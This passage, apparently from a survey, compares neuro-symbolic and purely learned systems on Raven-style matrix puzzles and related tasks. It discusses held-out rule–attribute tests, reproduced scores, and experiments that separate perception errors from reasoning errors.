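The argument for explicit rules is clearest for attribute–rule pairs that a system has never seen together. The usual test removes every puzzle containing a given pair, such as progression on colour, from the training set and includes that pair in every test puzzle. The training set still contains progression on other attributes and other rules on colour.

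Wu and colleagues tested SCL on nine withheld pairs in all seven configurations. It averaged 90.0%, only two points below its accuracy on validation puzzles with familiar pairs. Its largest drop was eight points, on constant colour. CoPINet's accuracy fell about 15 points from a validation score that was already below 50%.

Hersche and colleagues used the same method for NVSA, but only with objects side by side, and added two pairs that involve arithmetic. NVSA scored 99.9% or 100% on seven of the eleven pairs. The other four were:

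| Withheld pair | NVSA's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Progression on type | 81.8% |
| Progression on colour | 81.7% |
| Arithmetic on colour | 80.9% |
| Arithmetic on size | 77.8% |

This comparison set NVSA against LEN, a purely learned network from 2019, and CoPINet. On the nine pairs without arithmetic, LEN averaged 26.0% and CoPINet 34.2%, against 95.9% for NVSA. But LEN and CoPINet reach only 41.4% and 46.1% on ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles, so they had not learned the familiar pairs well either. Their scores came from experiments by Wu and colleagues for the paper that introduced SCL, but Hersche and colleagues left SCL out of the table.

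Including SCL would have changed the conclusion. NVSA solves all ordinary side-by-side puzzles, and its accuracy fell by about four points on the nine pairs, while SCL's fell by about two. These results show that a purely learned network can handle this kind of novelty nearly as well as a system with every rule written in. They don't show that SCL generalises better, because the experiments used different configurations and amounts of training data.

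Since NVSA already had the formula for every rule, its lower scores on four pairs reflect how well it had learned to read the values. The test would be harder for a system that had to work out the formulas from examples.

The way I-RAVEN builds its candidate answers also inflates these scores. Suppose a system cannot handle progression on colour but handles all the other attributes correctly. Usually only one wrong candidate differs from the right answer in colour alone, so the system can reach 50% by guessing between the two. It can do better on puzzles with two objects, because often none of the wrong candidates differs in the colour of the relevant object. NVSA's success rate on the withheld pair itself could therefore be much lower than the 80% it scores on some pairs.

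### Learned rules and a rival that could not share

Learn-VRF offers a fairer test of reasoning than NVSA because it has to learn its formulas from examples. Hersche and colleagues used puzzles with one centred object and withheld eleven rule-attribute pairs from training. Learn-VRF scored between 98.8% and 100% on each pair. It received the true attribute values as input, so perception could not cause errors.

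SCL's main baseline was a set of ordinary three-layer networks, one for each attribute. These networks scored 97.6% on ordinary puzzles with one centred object but averaged about 42% on the withheld pairs. This failure was almost inevitable, because nothing the size network learned about progression could transfer to the colour network. The comparison shows that sharing rules between attributes helps, and SCL does that without explicit formulas. A single network that handled every attribute would have been a better baseline.

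The rival network scored 14.8% when puzzles with constant type were withheld from training, far below the 50% that a system could get by ignoring type. The type always changed along the row in the training puzzles, so the network probably learned that it must change and rejected the correct answer. Marcus's networks made the same kind of mistake with binary digits.

Hersche and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, which averaged 87.6% on the same pairs without training on the puzzles. They note that its training text might have included matrix puzzles, so it is unclear which pairs were new to it.

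The restriction to one centred object matters for Learn-VRF because that configuration has no position rules, and Learn-VRF's formula can't express two of RAVEN's position rules. Given the true attribute values, it averaged 84.1% in-distribution on I-RAVEN, below the 87.1% of the separate networks and the 88.1% that NVSA achieved from the pictures. It scored at least 99.1% on the four configurations without position rules. On the 2×2 grid it scored 73.5%, close to the 76.1% of puzzles there that contain only rules it can express. On the 3×3 grid it scored 50.9%, although 73.3% of puzzles there contain only such rules, so the missing rules don't explain all of its errors.

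Hersche and colleagues justify their choice by noting that when a puzzle has two parts, a rule can apply to one and not the other, which makes it unclear what counts as a withheld pair. This ambiguity is a good reason to avoid side-by-side layouts, and it also weakens NVSA's test, which used them. But it doesn't justify leaving out the 2×2 and 3×3 grids, which have only one part per panel and would have tested Learn-VRF on the rules it can't express.

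ARLC's and Rel-SAR's designers also tested them on unseen pairs. Only the version of ARLC that learns its rules from scratch provides a real test. Sun and colleagues suspect that Rel-SAR's weak point is the network that chooses its multipliers, the only part of its reasoning that works like a purely learned system.

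## Tests of many systems on held-out attributes and rules

PGM has eight versions, or splits, each with a fixed set of training puzzles and a fixed set of test puzzles. This makes scores from different teams easier to compare than scores on tests that designers made for their own systems.

Barrett and colleagues defined the splits by triples of a rule, a kind of object and an attribute, such as progression on the colour of shapes. PGM allows 29 such triples. The table gives the accuracy of WReN, their network that compares panels in pairs. The validation puzzles follow the same pattern as the training puzzles, so the gap between validation and test accuracy shows how much accuracy falls on the new kinds of puzzle.

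| Split | What is new in the test puzzles | Validation | Test | Test, trained with rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Interpolation | Sizes and colours that lie between the training values | 79.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Two attributes that never followed rules in the same puzzle | 46.7% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Held-out triple pairs | Two familiar triples that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
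| Held-out triples | One of seven triples that never occurred at all | 63.4% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Held-out line type | Any rule on the type of lines | 59.5% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Held-out shape colour | Any rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Extrapolation | Sizes and colours from the upper half of the scale | 69.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

WReN did fairly well on attribute values between those seen in training and had some success with new combinations of familiar triples. Its accuracy was close to chance when a rule acted on an attribute that had never followed that rule, or any rule, in training. Rule labels helped a good deal with the new combinations but hardly at all with the new triples and attributes. On the shape-colour split, they raised accuracy on validation puzzles, which resemble the training ones, from 59.1% to 85.2%, but test accuracy stayed at chance.

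The extrapolation result is harder to interpret. Barrett and colleagues point out that these puzzles have the same rules as the interpolation puzzles, so WReN may have failed because it could not recognise sizes and shades outside its training range.

### Later scores on PGM

Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, collected the scores of six later networks on all eight splits and added those of their own network, PoNG. The best scores are:

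| Split | WReN, without rule labels | Best later score | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6% | 99.1% | DRNet |
| Interpolation | 64.4% | 91.6% | Slot Abstractor |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | 93.7% | DRNet |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9% | 97.7% | PoNG |
| Held-out triples | 19.0% | 48.8% | DRNet |
| Held-out line type | 14.4% | 30.1% | MRNet |
| Held-out shape colour | 12.5% | 16.9% | MRNet |
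| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 39.3% | Slot Abstractor |

Purely learned networks have nearly solved the splits that recombine familiar triples, which looked like a serious obstacle in 2018. They have made much less progress on the splits that require applying a rule to a new attribute. DRNet scores 99.1% on the neutral split and 13.1% on held-out shape colour.

The Slot Abstractor's two records came on an easier test than it appears, because part of the system was trained on the withheld values. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, built it from a perception part that divides each panel into objects and a reasoning part that works on comparisons between them. They trained the perception part to redraw panels from the neutral split, then froze it. The neutral puzzles use every size and colour, including those that the interpolation and extrapolation splits withhold. The reasoning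 part was not trained on the withheld values, and the system's 39.3% on extrapolation is still well above what other networks reach.

None of the seven networks has explicit rules, and the only reported NVSA score is for the neutral split. So this comparison has no neuro-symbolic score for PGM's hardest splits, where explicit rules should help most.

### Attributes that never vary in training

A-I-RAVEN fills part of that gap. Małkiński and Mańdziuk made it partly because PGM is so large that using it takes a lot of computation. Each version of A-I-RAVEN is the same size as I-RAVEN, with 42,000 training puzzles in the same seven configurations.

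In each of the four main versions, one attribute is constant along every row in training and validation but follows progression, arithmetic or distribute three in the test. One of these versions covers both number and position. Three more versions do the same with two attributes at once. The last three involve only colour, which follows one of the other rules in training instead of staying constant. In one of them, for example, colour always follows progression in training and never does in the test.

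Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 systems on every version: 11 purely learned ones, and PrAE and ALANS. They used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule for all of them, gave all of them rule labels, and averaged three runs. They later put PoNG through the same tests. These are the test scores of five of the systems:

| Held out in training | SCL | DRNet | PoNG | PrAE | ALANS |
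|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary I-RAVEN) | 83.4% | 90.9% | 95.9% | 19.5% | 27.0% |
| Number and position | 76.7% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 68.2% | 16.0% |
| Colour | 65.1% | 70.0% | 80.3% | 47.9% | 15.2% |
| Size | 65.6% | 54.3% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 23.3% |
| Type | 49.5% | 44.3% | 59.4% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
| Colour and size | 40.8% | 38.3% | 44.7% | 30.0% | 15.1% |
| Size and type | 33.5% | 31.6% | 32.1% | 25.6% | 15.7% |
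| Colour and type | 32.0% | 29.5% | 34.3% | 26.7% | 17.7% |

Of the original 13 systems, SCL, which applies the same small networks to every attribute, had the best average across all ten versions, at 56.3%. DRNet averaged 54.8%, and RelBase, a small network made mostly of convolutional layers, averaged 54.1%. Size does not explain SCL's lead over DRNet, since SCL has 0.6 million trainable weights and DRNet has 24.7 million.

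With colour and type held out, SCL scored 96.4% on the validation puzzles but 32.0% on the test. In its designers' tests it lost only about two points, but there the attribute being tested still followed other rules in training. Sharing small networks between attributes was not enough when an attribute never changed along a row in training.

### What ignoring an attribute would score

The scores overstate how well the systems generalise. A system that ignores the held-out attribute and gets everything else right can still score about 50% because of how I-RAVEN builds its candidate answers. If it ignores two attributes, it is left with about four candidates and scores roughly 25%.

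By this standard, DRNet's 70.0% on colour and SCL's 65.6% on size suggest some transfer. On type, none of the 13 systems beat a system that ignored type and got everything else right. The scores below 50% suggest that some networks, rather than ignoring type, had learned to expect it to be constant and so rejected the correct answer. With colour and type both held out, the best of the 13 scored 32.0%, not far above the roughly 25% that a system ignoring both could score.

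Type may be the hardest attribute because it has no obvious order. An image network can learn the order of sizes from the pixels, since a large object fills more of them than a small one. The pixels don't show that a pentagon comes between a square and a hexagon, and a network trained only on rows where the shape stays constant has not needed to learn this. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the large gap between SCL's scores on size and on type.

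The number-and-position version needs a different correction because four of the seven configurations have only one object in each part of the panel. Number and position cannot vary there, so the test contains nothing new, and the systems were close to perfect. If DRNet answered all of those puzzles correctly, its 77.5% overall means it scored about 47.5% on the three configurations with grids.

### PoNG and what its parts contribute

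PoNG outperformed all 13 systems in nine of the ten versions. It encodes each panel as a vector and passes the nine vectors of a completed matrix through blocks with four parallel routes. One route mixes information across all the panels, and another detects larger patterns within the vectors. The other two split the matrix into rows, or pairs of rows, process each group with the same weights, and rescale the results within each group. The rescaling makes later layers depend more on how values compare than on the values themselves.

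Małkiński and Mańdziuk removed PoNG's parts one at a time. Removing the rescaling raised accuracy on ordinary I-RAVEN by 0.1 points, but lowered it by 4.9 points on held-out colour and 6.9 on held-out size. Tuning on in-distribution puzzles alone would therefore have given no reason to keep the rescaling.

Some of PoNG's lead comes from rule labels. It has two separate outputs that predict the rules, weighted at 25 and 5 in training, against 1 for the other systems. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk removed both outputs, PoNG scored 72.1% on colour, 64.9% on size and 49.0% on type, about level with the best of the 13.

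PoNG scores 80.3% on A-I-RAVEN's held-out colour but 12.6%, which is chance level, on PGM's held-out shape colour. Two differences between the datasets probably explain most of this gap. First, PGM puzzles have few rules, so the colour rule is often the only one, and a network that misses it has no other rule to help it choose an answer. Second, when an attribute has no rule in PGM, its values either stay the same across the whole matrix or vary at random as a distraction. Training on such puzzles rewards a network for ignoring the colour of shapes, whereas in A-I-RAVEN a network has to check that colour is constant to reject some of the candidates.

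### Published and reproduced scores

PrAE and ALANS did badly in these tests, and at first sight that is strong evidence against explicit rules. But both also did badly on ordinary I-RAVEN, where nothing was held out. Several purely learned systems fell well short of their published scores too:

| System | I-RAVEN, published | I-RAVEN, Małkiński and Mańdziuk |
|---|---|---|
| CPCNet | 98.5% | 70.4% |
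| DRNet | 97.6% | 90.9% |
| PredRNet | 96.5% | 88.8% |
| STSN | 95.7% | 59.0% |
| SCL | 95.0% | 83.4% |
| RelBase | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| MRNet | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| ALANS | 78.5% | 27.0% |
| PrAE | 77.0% | 19.5% |

Some designers tune the training to their system or add altered copies of the puzzles to the training data. Małkiński and Mańdziuk did neither, which explains why most of the scores fell, but not why they fell so unevenly. RelBase's score hardly changed, while STSN, which divides panels into objects before reasoning about them, lost 37 points. STSN's three runs also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. In the version with size and type held out, it stayed at chance even on the validation puzzles, so training can evidently fail for a purely learned system too.

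PrAE's published 77.0% is not really comparable with the new figure, because it came from training on the 2×2 grid alone. On that configuration, PrAE scored 85.4% in its designers' tests. It scored 36.8% in tests by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, who trained it on the same number of 2×2 puzzles plus 36,000 others. The rules had not changed, so the difference must come from how well its perception module learned to read the panels.

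### Why PrAE and ALANS failed to train

PrAE and ALANS were originally trained in stages, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a single training recipe for all 13 systems, with no separate stages. The most likely explanation for the low scores of PrAE and ALANS is that they never got through the difficult early part of training. Małkiński and Mańdziuk have published their code, so rerunning both systems with the stages restored could test this.

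ALANS's results fit this explanation well. Its accuracy on the validation puzzles, which contain nothing new, was between 15.2% and 27.0% on all twelve datasets that Małkiński and Mańdziuk tried. A system's ability to generalise cannot be measured if it has not learned the familiar puzzles, so ALANS's 15.2% on held-out colour should not count for or against its design.

PrAE, by contrast, did learn something on A-I-RAVEN. Its validation accuracy was 60.9% with colour held constant and 80.1% with number and position held constant, against 19.4% on ordinary I-RAVEN. A constant attribute probably makes training easier, because PrAE has fewer rules to tell apart while its readings are still poor. As a result, it scored higher on the test with a new rule on colour (47.9%) than on the test with nothing new (19.5%). The order of these two scores doesn't measure generalisation, but the drop from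 validation to test within each version is somewhat informative.

### What a constant attribute teaches the perception module

If the perception module read the panels correctly, a new rule on colour would not lower PrAE's accuracy. PrAE lost 13 points on held-out colour, so rows of constant colour may not be enough to teach the module to recognise the colours.

There is good reason to think they are not, because only progression and arithmetic force PrAE's colour network to put the shades in order. Suppose the network consistently labels light grey as shade 3, mid grey as shade 7 and dark grey as shade 1. A row of three light panels becomes 3, 3, 3, which fits the constant rule, so PrAE picks the right answer and training doesn't correct the error. Distribute three doesn't expose it either, since that rule only requires the same three values to appear in every row. But a test row that runs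 from light to dark becomes 3, 7, 1, which fits no progression.

This leads to a prediction. PrAE should lose a lot when colour is constant or follows distribute three in training, and little when it follows progression or arithmetic. The three versions that replace the constant rule on colour make it possible to check. Because the systems start from different levels, the last three columns show the loss as a share of each system's gain over guessing in validation:

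| Rule on colour in training | PrAE, validation | PrAE, test | PrAE's loss | SCL's loss | DRNet's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60.9% | 47.9% | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| Distribute three | 63.4% | 55.1% | 16% | 28% | 39% |
| Progression | 65.1% | 62.3% | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Arithmetic | 43.4% | 43.0% | 1% | 34% | 33% |

The prediction holds for PrAE. With constant colours it loses the same share of its gain as SCL, so its explicit rules bring no advantage. Once the training puzzles contain rows that put the shades in order, PrAE loses very little, while the two purely learned networks still lose between a sixth and a third. If this reading is right, explicit rules carry over to new attribute–rule pairs, but only after the perception module has learned the order of the values in training.

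The evidence is weak, though, because PrAE's accuracy is low throughout and its three arithmetic runs differed so much (a standard deviation of more than 26 points) that at least one of them probably failed. The small losses could also mean that PrAE never learned to read colour, since a system that guessed between the candidates that differ in colour would score the same in validation and test. That wouldn't explain why PrAE lost 13 points after training on constant colours, but it could account for part of the pattern. Comparing PrAE's colour readings with the true shades after each kind of training would show whether it had learned to read colour.

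The same problem affects size and type. When size was constant in training, PrAE lost 39% of its gain over guessing and SCL lost 35%. When type was constant, PrAE lost 50% and SCL lost 56%.

### Leaving out a whole rule

*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Li, 2025) withholds rules from every attribute, whereas A-I-RAVEN withholds a rule from only one. One I-RAVEN training set omitted progression, and the other omitted both progression and arithmetic. Li tested each system on the rules it had seen and on the omitted ones.

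Two of the systems, CoPINet and DCNet, work from pictures. The third was a Transformer that Li trained from scratch on text, in which numbers stand for each object's type, size, colour and angle.

| System | Progression omitted: familiar rules | Progression omitted: omitted rule | Both omitted: familiar rules | Both omitted: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on text | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
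| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| DCNet | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

The Transformer's result is the most useful because the model received the attribute values as text and so could not misread a picture. Its accuracy still fell by about half when progression was new, and by two thirds when arithmetic was new as well. This fall must come from reasoning. For networks that work from pictures, the A-I-RAVEN scores cannot separate errors in reasoning from errors in reading the picture.

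The Transformer's wrong answers were also often nearly right. On puzzles with one centred object and progression omitted, it predicted 96.9% of the symbols correctly but chose the right answer only 45.3% of the time. The candidates often differ in only one or two symbols, so a single wrong symbol can make it choose the wrong answer. The score is again close to the 50% that a system would get by solving everything except one attribute.

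The experiment shows that these networks don't come up with a rule missing from their training. It doesn't show that they fail to apply a rule they know to something new, so Li's conclusion that the systems rely on memorised patterns more than on abstract reasoning goes further than the experiment allows. There is little reason to expect a network that has never seen progression to produce it, and a person who knew only the other three rules might not think of it either.

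Li tested no neuro-symbolic system. ALANS would be the most interesting one to test, since PrAE and NVSA already have the omitted rules on their lists. So far, the only evidence on ALANS comes from its designers.

### Testing one rule in many forms

A network can also score well on ordinary puzzles without having learned any single rule reliably, because an answer can be right for several reasons. Odouard and Mitchell (2022) tested for this by examining individual rules in their various forms. According to Whitehouse's (2023) summary in *Symbolic Synthesis of Neural Networks*, several networks with high scores on RAVEN did poorly on these tests.

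Whitehouse turned the idea into a simpler task, in which a network is given a complete and correct matrix and must classify whether colour is constant along the rows. It has only 128 training examples. Whitehouse compared an ordinary network with versions in which a short symbolic program, found by evolutionary search, adds fixed features to the network's internal representation. The versions with programs had a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy. More of them did very well on the validation puzzles, but more of them also did badly. Whitehouse generated the training and validation matrices in the same way, so the experiment tests learning from few examples, not generalisation to new kinds of puzzle.

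### The same comparison on questions about photographs

*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) compares the two designs more broadly, using questions about photographs instead of matrix puzzles. Its neuro-symbolic systems turn each question into a small program and run it on a list of the objects in the picture and their relations, while its end-to-end systems are single networks. The neuro-symbolic systems mostly lost less accuracy on three of the four kinds of test. For example, when the questions changed by one object, the best end-to-end network fell from 89.1% to 73.3%, while the best neuro-symbolic system stayed at about 74%. The fourth test moved the systems to a different dataset of the same kind. On its open questions, one neuro-symbolic system fell from 60.1% to 8.3%, while an end-to-end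 network fell only from 81.8% to 78.7%. Most of the programs that Zhu and colleagues checked by hand were correct, but 80.2% of the programs for open questions looked for an object that was missing from the list, sometimes only because the perception module had given it a different label, such as "bed" for a mattress.

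## Experiments that separate perception from reasoning

When a system with separate perception and reasoning modules gives a wrong answer, either module may be at fault. Researchers can find out which by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The most direct way is to replace the perception module's readings with the true attribute values. With perception made perfect, every remaining error comes from reasoning. Researchers can also deliberately weaken a module, swap it for a different type, or check its output against RAVEN's annotations, which record every attribute value and rule. Purely learned systems are harder to examine this way because they have no point at which to insert the true values.

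### ALANS with true values and with unrelated codes

Zhang and colleagues changed each module of ALANS in turn. They tested the results on the splits that withhold rules from training, with candidates generated as in I-RAVEN:

| Version | Systematicity | Productivity | Localism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALANS with true attribute values | 84.85% | 86.55% | 90.95% |
| ALANS | 64.80% | 65.55% | 65.90% |
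| ALANS with unrelated matrices for the numbers | 52.80% | 32.10% | 50.70% |
| Best purely learned network | 24.90% | 29.10% | 31.85% |

On the systematicity split, the true values removed 20 of ALANS's 35 points of error. The other 15 points come from reasoning.

The new rules themselves do not seem to have reduced accuracy. When given the true values, ALANS scored 83.2% on ordinary 3×3 puzzles, slightly lower than on each of the three splits. The comparison is rough because the tests contain different mixtures of rules, but it suggests that misread panels caused the 7.5-point loss on the splits when ALANS used its own perception module.

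The system did worst on colour. Averaged over the three splits, the perception module detected every object and read type and size correctly about 95% of the time, but it read colour correctly only 65% of the time. For colour, the reasoning module identified the right kind of rule (whether it links one, two or three panels) in 28% of cases, less than the one-third expected from guessing. It did so in only 69% of cases for type and 64% for size. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to uncertainty in the perception module's readings.

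The version with unrelated matrices tests the reasoning module by removing the link between each number and the next. Its accuracy fell most on the productivity split, where arithmetic is new, halving to only three points above CoPINet's. On the systematicity split it lost 12 points but stayed 28 points ahead of SCL, so most of its lead there must come from other parts of the design, such as its built-in operator types.

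Worse perception may also explain some of this drop, since the perception module learns less from the rules if they are harder to fit. Testing the unrelated matrices with true attribute values would show how much of the drop comes from reasoning alone.

Even with perfect perception, a system that has to work out the rules can score lower than systems that have them written in. Given the true attribute values on RAVEN's 3×3 grid, ALANS, which works out its rules, scored 87.0%. NVSA's reasoning module and the unrestricted version of PrAE's, which both have the rules written in, reached about 97%.

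### How errors add up over many objects

If a perception module reads each object correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of reading a whole puzzle correctly falls steeply as the panels fill up:

| Objects in each panel | One panel fully correct | All eight context panels fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 66% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% |
| 9 | 63% | 2.5% |

To read all eight nine-object panels correctly in nine puzzles out of ten, the module would need an accuracy of about 99.85% per object.

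PrAE tolerates some misreadings, but it still suffers when panels hold more objects. Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE on 2×2 grids, then compared its readings and its choice of rules with RAVEN's annotations:

| Attribute | Objects read correctly, 2×2 | Objects read correctly, 3×3 | Rule identified, 2×2 | Rule identified, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85.15% | 62.69% | 88.10% | 37.45% |
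| Type | 99.95% | 83.49% | 99.75% | 63.95% |
| Size | 71.26% | 71.42% | 90.45% | 65.30% |
| Number or position | 99.79% | 99.71% | 90.55% | 92.80% |

For number and position, the reading scores measure whether PrAE detected the objects.

PrAE's accuracy at identifying rules fell most for colour, from 88.10% on the 2×2 grid to 37.45% on the 3×3 grid. The number of objects explains only part of this fall, because PrAE also read the colour of individual objects less well on a grid it had never seen in training. Size is a cleaner test because PrAE read it equally well on both grids. Its accuracy on size rules still fell by 25 points, so the extra objects are the likely cause. Number and position rules depend only on detecting objects, which PrAE did almost perfectly, and it identified these rules at least as well on the larger grid.

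The size scores also show that PrAE's errors are not independent. With a single centred object, PrAE read size correctly only 68.45% of the time. Independent errors would leave all eight context panels correct in about 5% of puzzles, yet PrAE identified the size rule in 98.95%. Its errors must be fairly consistent. If it always reads size 3 as 4 and size 4 as 5, it can still recognise a constant row or a steady rise, although every reading counts as a mistake. Consistency is probably harder to maintain when a panel holds nine objects, because one stray reading makes the panel look mixed.

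Identifying the rule doesn't guarantee the right answer. On RAVEN puzzles with one object inside another, PrAE identified the rules on every attribute more than 92% of the time but solved only 48.05% of the puzzles. It detected objects correctly in only 71.73% of the regions in these puzzles. If the system misreads the context panels consistently, it can still identify the rule, but a candidate answer misread in a different way won't match its prediction.

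Better perception removes most of the errors in reading panels. When Hersche and colleagues trained PrAE's perception networks on attribute labels, separately for each configuration, the networks read 93.56% of whole panels correctly on the 2×2 grid and 73.95% on the 3×3 grid. NVSA's perception module, also trained on attribute labels, reached 99.83% and 98.61%. Its 3×3 accuracy was only 85.70% when the training loss used one randomly chosen object at a time instead of all the objects in a panel at once.

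Xu and colleagues trained object detectors on 4,200 labelled images, and the detectors averaged 96.24% accuracy. Their algebraic system scored 89.7% on I-RAVEN's 3×3 grid, where PrAE scored 45.6%. Both systems have hand-designed rules, so the gap must come largely from perception. However, PrAE had no attribute labels and had never trained on that grid.

### Reading new combinations of values

Accurate perception of familiar objects may not carry over to new ones. Hersche and colleagues tested this by withholding combinations of values from NVSA's perception module, using 2×2 grids that each contained one object. In one example, training includes every shape in the first position and triangles in all four positions. The test contains squares, pentagons, hexagons and circles in the other three positions, so the module has seen every shape and every position, but not these pairings.

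NVSA's standard encoding scored 0% on all six pairs of attributes. Binding makes every object's vector unrelated to the others. The vector for a square in position 2 is no closer to that of a square in position 1 than to that of any other object, so learning one doesn't help the module recognise the other. Training also lowers the scores of unseen objects, because the loss pushes down the score of every object that isn't in the panel.

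Hersche and colleagues then tried an encoding that keeps the attributes apart:

object = (R₁ ⊙ type) ⊕ (R₂ ⊙ size) ⊕ (R₃ ⊙ colour) ⊕ (R₄ ⊙ position)

Here ⊙ is binding, ⊕ is bundling, and R₁ to R₄ are fixed random vectors that mark which attribute each value belongs to. Binding the result to R₂ again gives back a noisy copy of the size, whatever the object's other values are. Colours and sizes also have ordered vectors. The lightest and darkest shades have opposite vectors, and the shades between them are evenly spaced in similarity, so the module can place a shade on a scale instead of treating it as a separate category.

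| Pair of attributes | Standard encoding | Changed encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 0% | 72.0% |
| Position and colour | 0% | 34.8% |
| Colour and size | 0% | 29.3% |
| Position and size | 0% | 15.1% |
| Position and type | 0% | 0% |
| Size and type | 0% | 0% |

Each of the four pairs that improved includes colour or size, so the ordering probably contributed to the improvement, but it wasn't enough for the size and type pair. Hersche and colleagues suggest that the spatial structure of the image network's filters may explain the two remaining failures.

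The changed encoding also has a disadvantage when a panel holds more than one object, because adding up separate attributes makes it hard to tell which values belong to which object. The standard encoding avoids this confusion and works well on panels with more objects than the training panels had. After training on 2×2 grids with one or two objects, the module read 97.3% of the panels with three or four objects correctly. After training on 3×3 grids with up to four objects, it read 91.8% of the panels with five objects and 67.8% of those with nine correctly.

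Explicit rules can't give a system the ability to recognise new combinations of type, size and colour, because that depends on how the perception module encodes an object. PrAE has a separate network for each of these attributes, so a new combination doesn't require any network to produce an output it hasn't produced before. That might give PrAE an advantage on this test, but Hersche and colleagues ran the test only on NVSA's perception module.

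### Swapping neural and symbolic modules

Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-based Analogical Reasoning in Neuro-symbolic Latent Spaces*, compared neural and symbolic versions of both the input and the reasoning. One network learns to compress a panel's true attribute values into a vector and recover them from it. A second network then learns to produce the same vector from the panel's image. For each attribute–rule pair, a small network learns to detect from these vectors whether a row follows the rule.

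A panel can therefore enter as a picture or as symbols. Either the small networks or an exact symbolic search can then do the reasoning. The search gets every puzzle right when it receives the true symbols, so the informative results on RAVEN are the other three:

| Configuration | Picture, neural reasoning | Picture, symbolic search | True symbols, neural reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centred object | 89.40% | 97.30% | 94.60% |
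| Side by side | 85.00% | 98.35% | 90.65% |
| One above the other | 89.10% | 98.95% | 91.90% |
| One inside another | 89.80% | 96.95% | 93.85% |
| 2×2 grid | 53.10% | 88.40% | 62.20% |
| 3×3 grid | 33.90% | 19.15% | 54.10% |
| Small grid inside a larger object | 31.90% | 34.15% | 59.40% |

On the 2×2 grid, neural reasoning was the weaker part. With pictures as input, replacing it with the symbolic search raised accuracy by 35 points, while keeping it and supplying true symbols added only nine. Some rules were especially hard for the small networks. The one that detects distribute three on colour had an F1 score of 0.61 on this grid, against 0.98 for one centred object. (F1 combines missed rules and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

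On the 3×3 grid, perception was the weaker part, and symbolic search did worse than neural reasoning on the same pictures. The search needs definite symbols, and a few wrong symbols can make the true rule seem to fail. The small neural networks work directly on the vectors and seem to tolerate small errors in them.

If perception errors and reasoning errors were independent, a system with both would score about the product of the two separate accuracies. On the 2×2 grid, the product is 55%, close to the actual score of 53.10%. On the 3×3 grid, the product is 10%, but neural reasoning reached 33.90%. Exact rules therefore help when perception is accurate but can hurt when it is poor.

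These results don't compare purely learned systems with neuro-symbolic ones, because the small networks also depend on a list of known rules. All the tests were in-distribution, so they show how the modules handle errors but not how they generalise.

Other researchers have applied similar methods to vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) used puzzles in the style of ARC, in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. Pairing a strong model for perception with a weaker one for reasoning gave nearly the accuracy of the strong model alone, and about 80% of failures came from misidentified objects. But perception isn't always the limit. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) asked models to learn a new visual concept from one example and a few counterexamples, and several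 failed even when given the correct attributes.

### Learning to reason from pictures or from symbols

The experiments on ALANS and NVSA show how much a system gains from correct symbols. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) asked whether a system that learns to recognise symbols (symbol grounding) thereby also learns to reason with them in new ways. They used Sudoku and KenKen puzzles drawn as small greyscale images, not matrix puzzles. Sudoku forbids repeated digits in a row, column or block, and KenKen adds arithmetic constraints on groups of cells.

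Shahid and Rothe's system, the iterative Logic Tensor Network (iLTN), holds a probability for every digit in every cell. They wrote the puzzle's rules as logical formulas. The system measures how badly the probabilities break these rules, adjusts the probabilities to reduce the violations, and repeats. Its training loss covers every step. The baseline, which they call "grounding-only", predicts the whole solution in one step.

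| What is new in the test | iLTN | One-step baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clues use the digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | 62% | 8% |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku | 52% | 22% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 36% | 4% |

Both systems recognised the training digits about 95% of the time, and Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of generalisation. That conclusion is less secure than they suggest, because their baseline trains on finished solutions, not just on recognising digits, and differs from iLTN in both architecture and training loss. The results mainly show that a system that reasons in steps generalises better than one that answers at once. The tests were also small, with only 50 puzzles for the new digits. In the arithmetic test, iLTN received the new rules as formulas, much as PrAE and NVSA do, so it did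 not have to discover the rules it used.

Neither system could name the unseen digits, but iLTN still solved 31 of the 50 puzzles, presumably because Shahid and Rothe counted a puzzle as solved when its constraints held. The rule against repeats requires only that a 7 look different from an 8. The constant and distribute-three rules in matrix puzzles are similar, because they don't depend on the order of the values.

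Shahid and Rothe trained a version of iLTN on true symbols instead of pictures. It scored 0.45 on satisfying the puzzle's constraints, against 0.76 for the full system, and solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average. They suspect that training on uncertain readings of the pictures makes the reasoning more robust.

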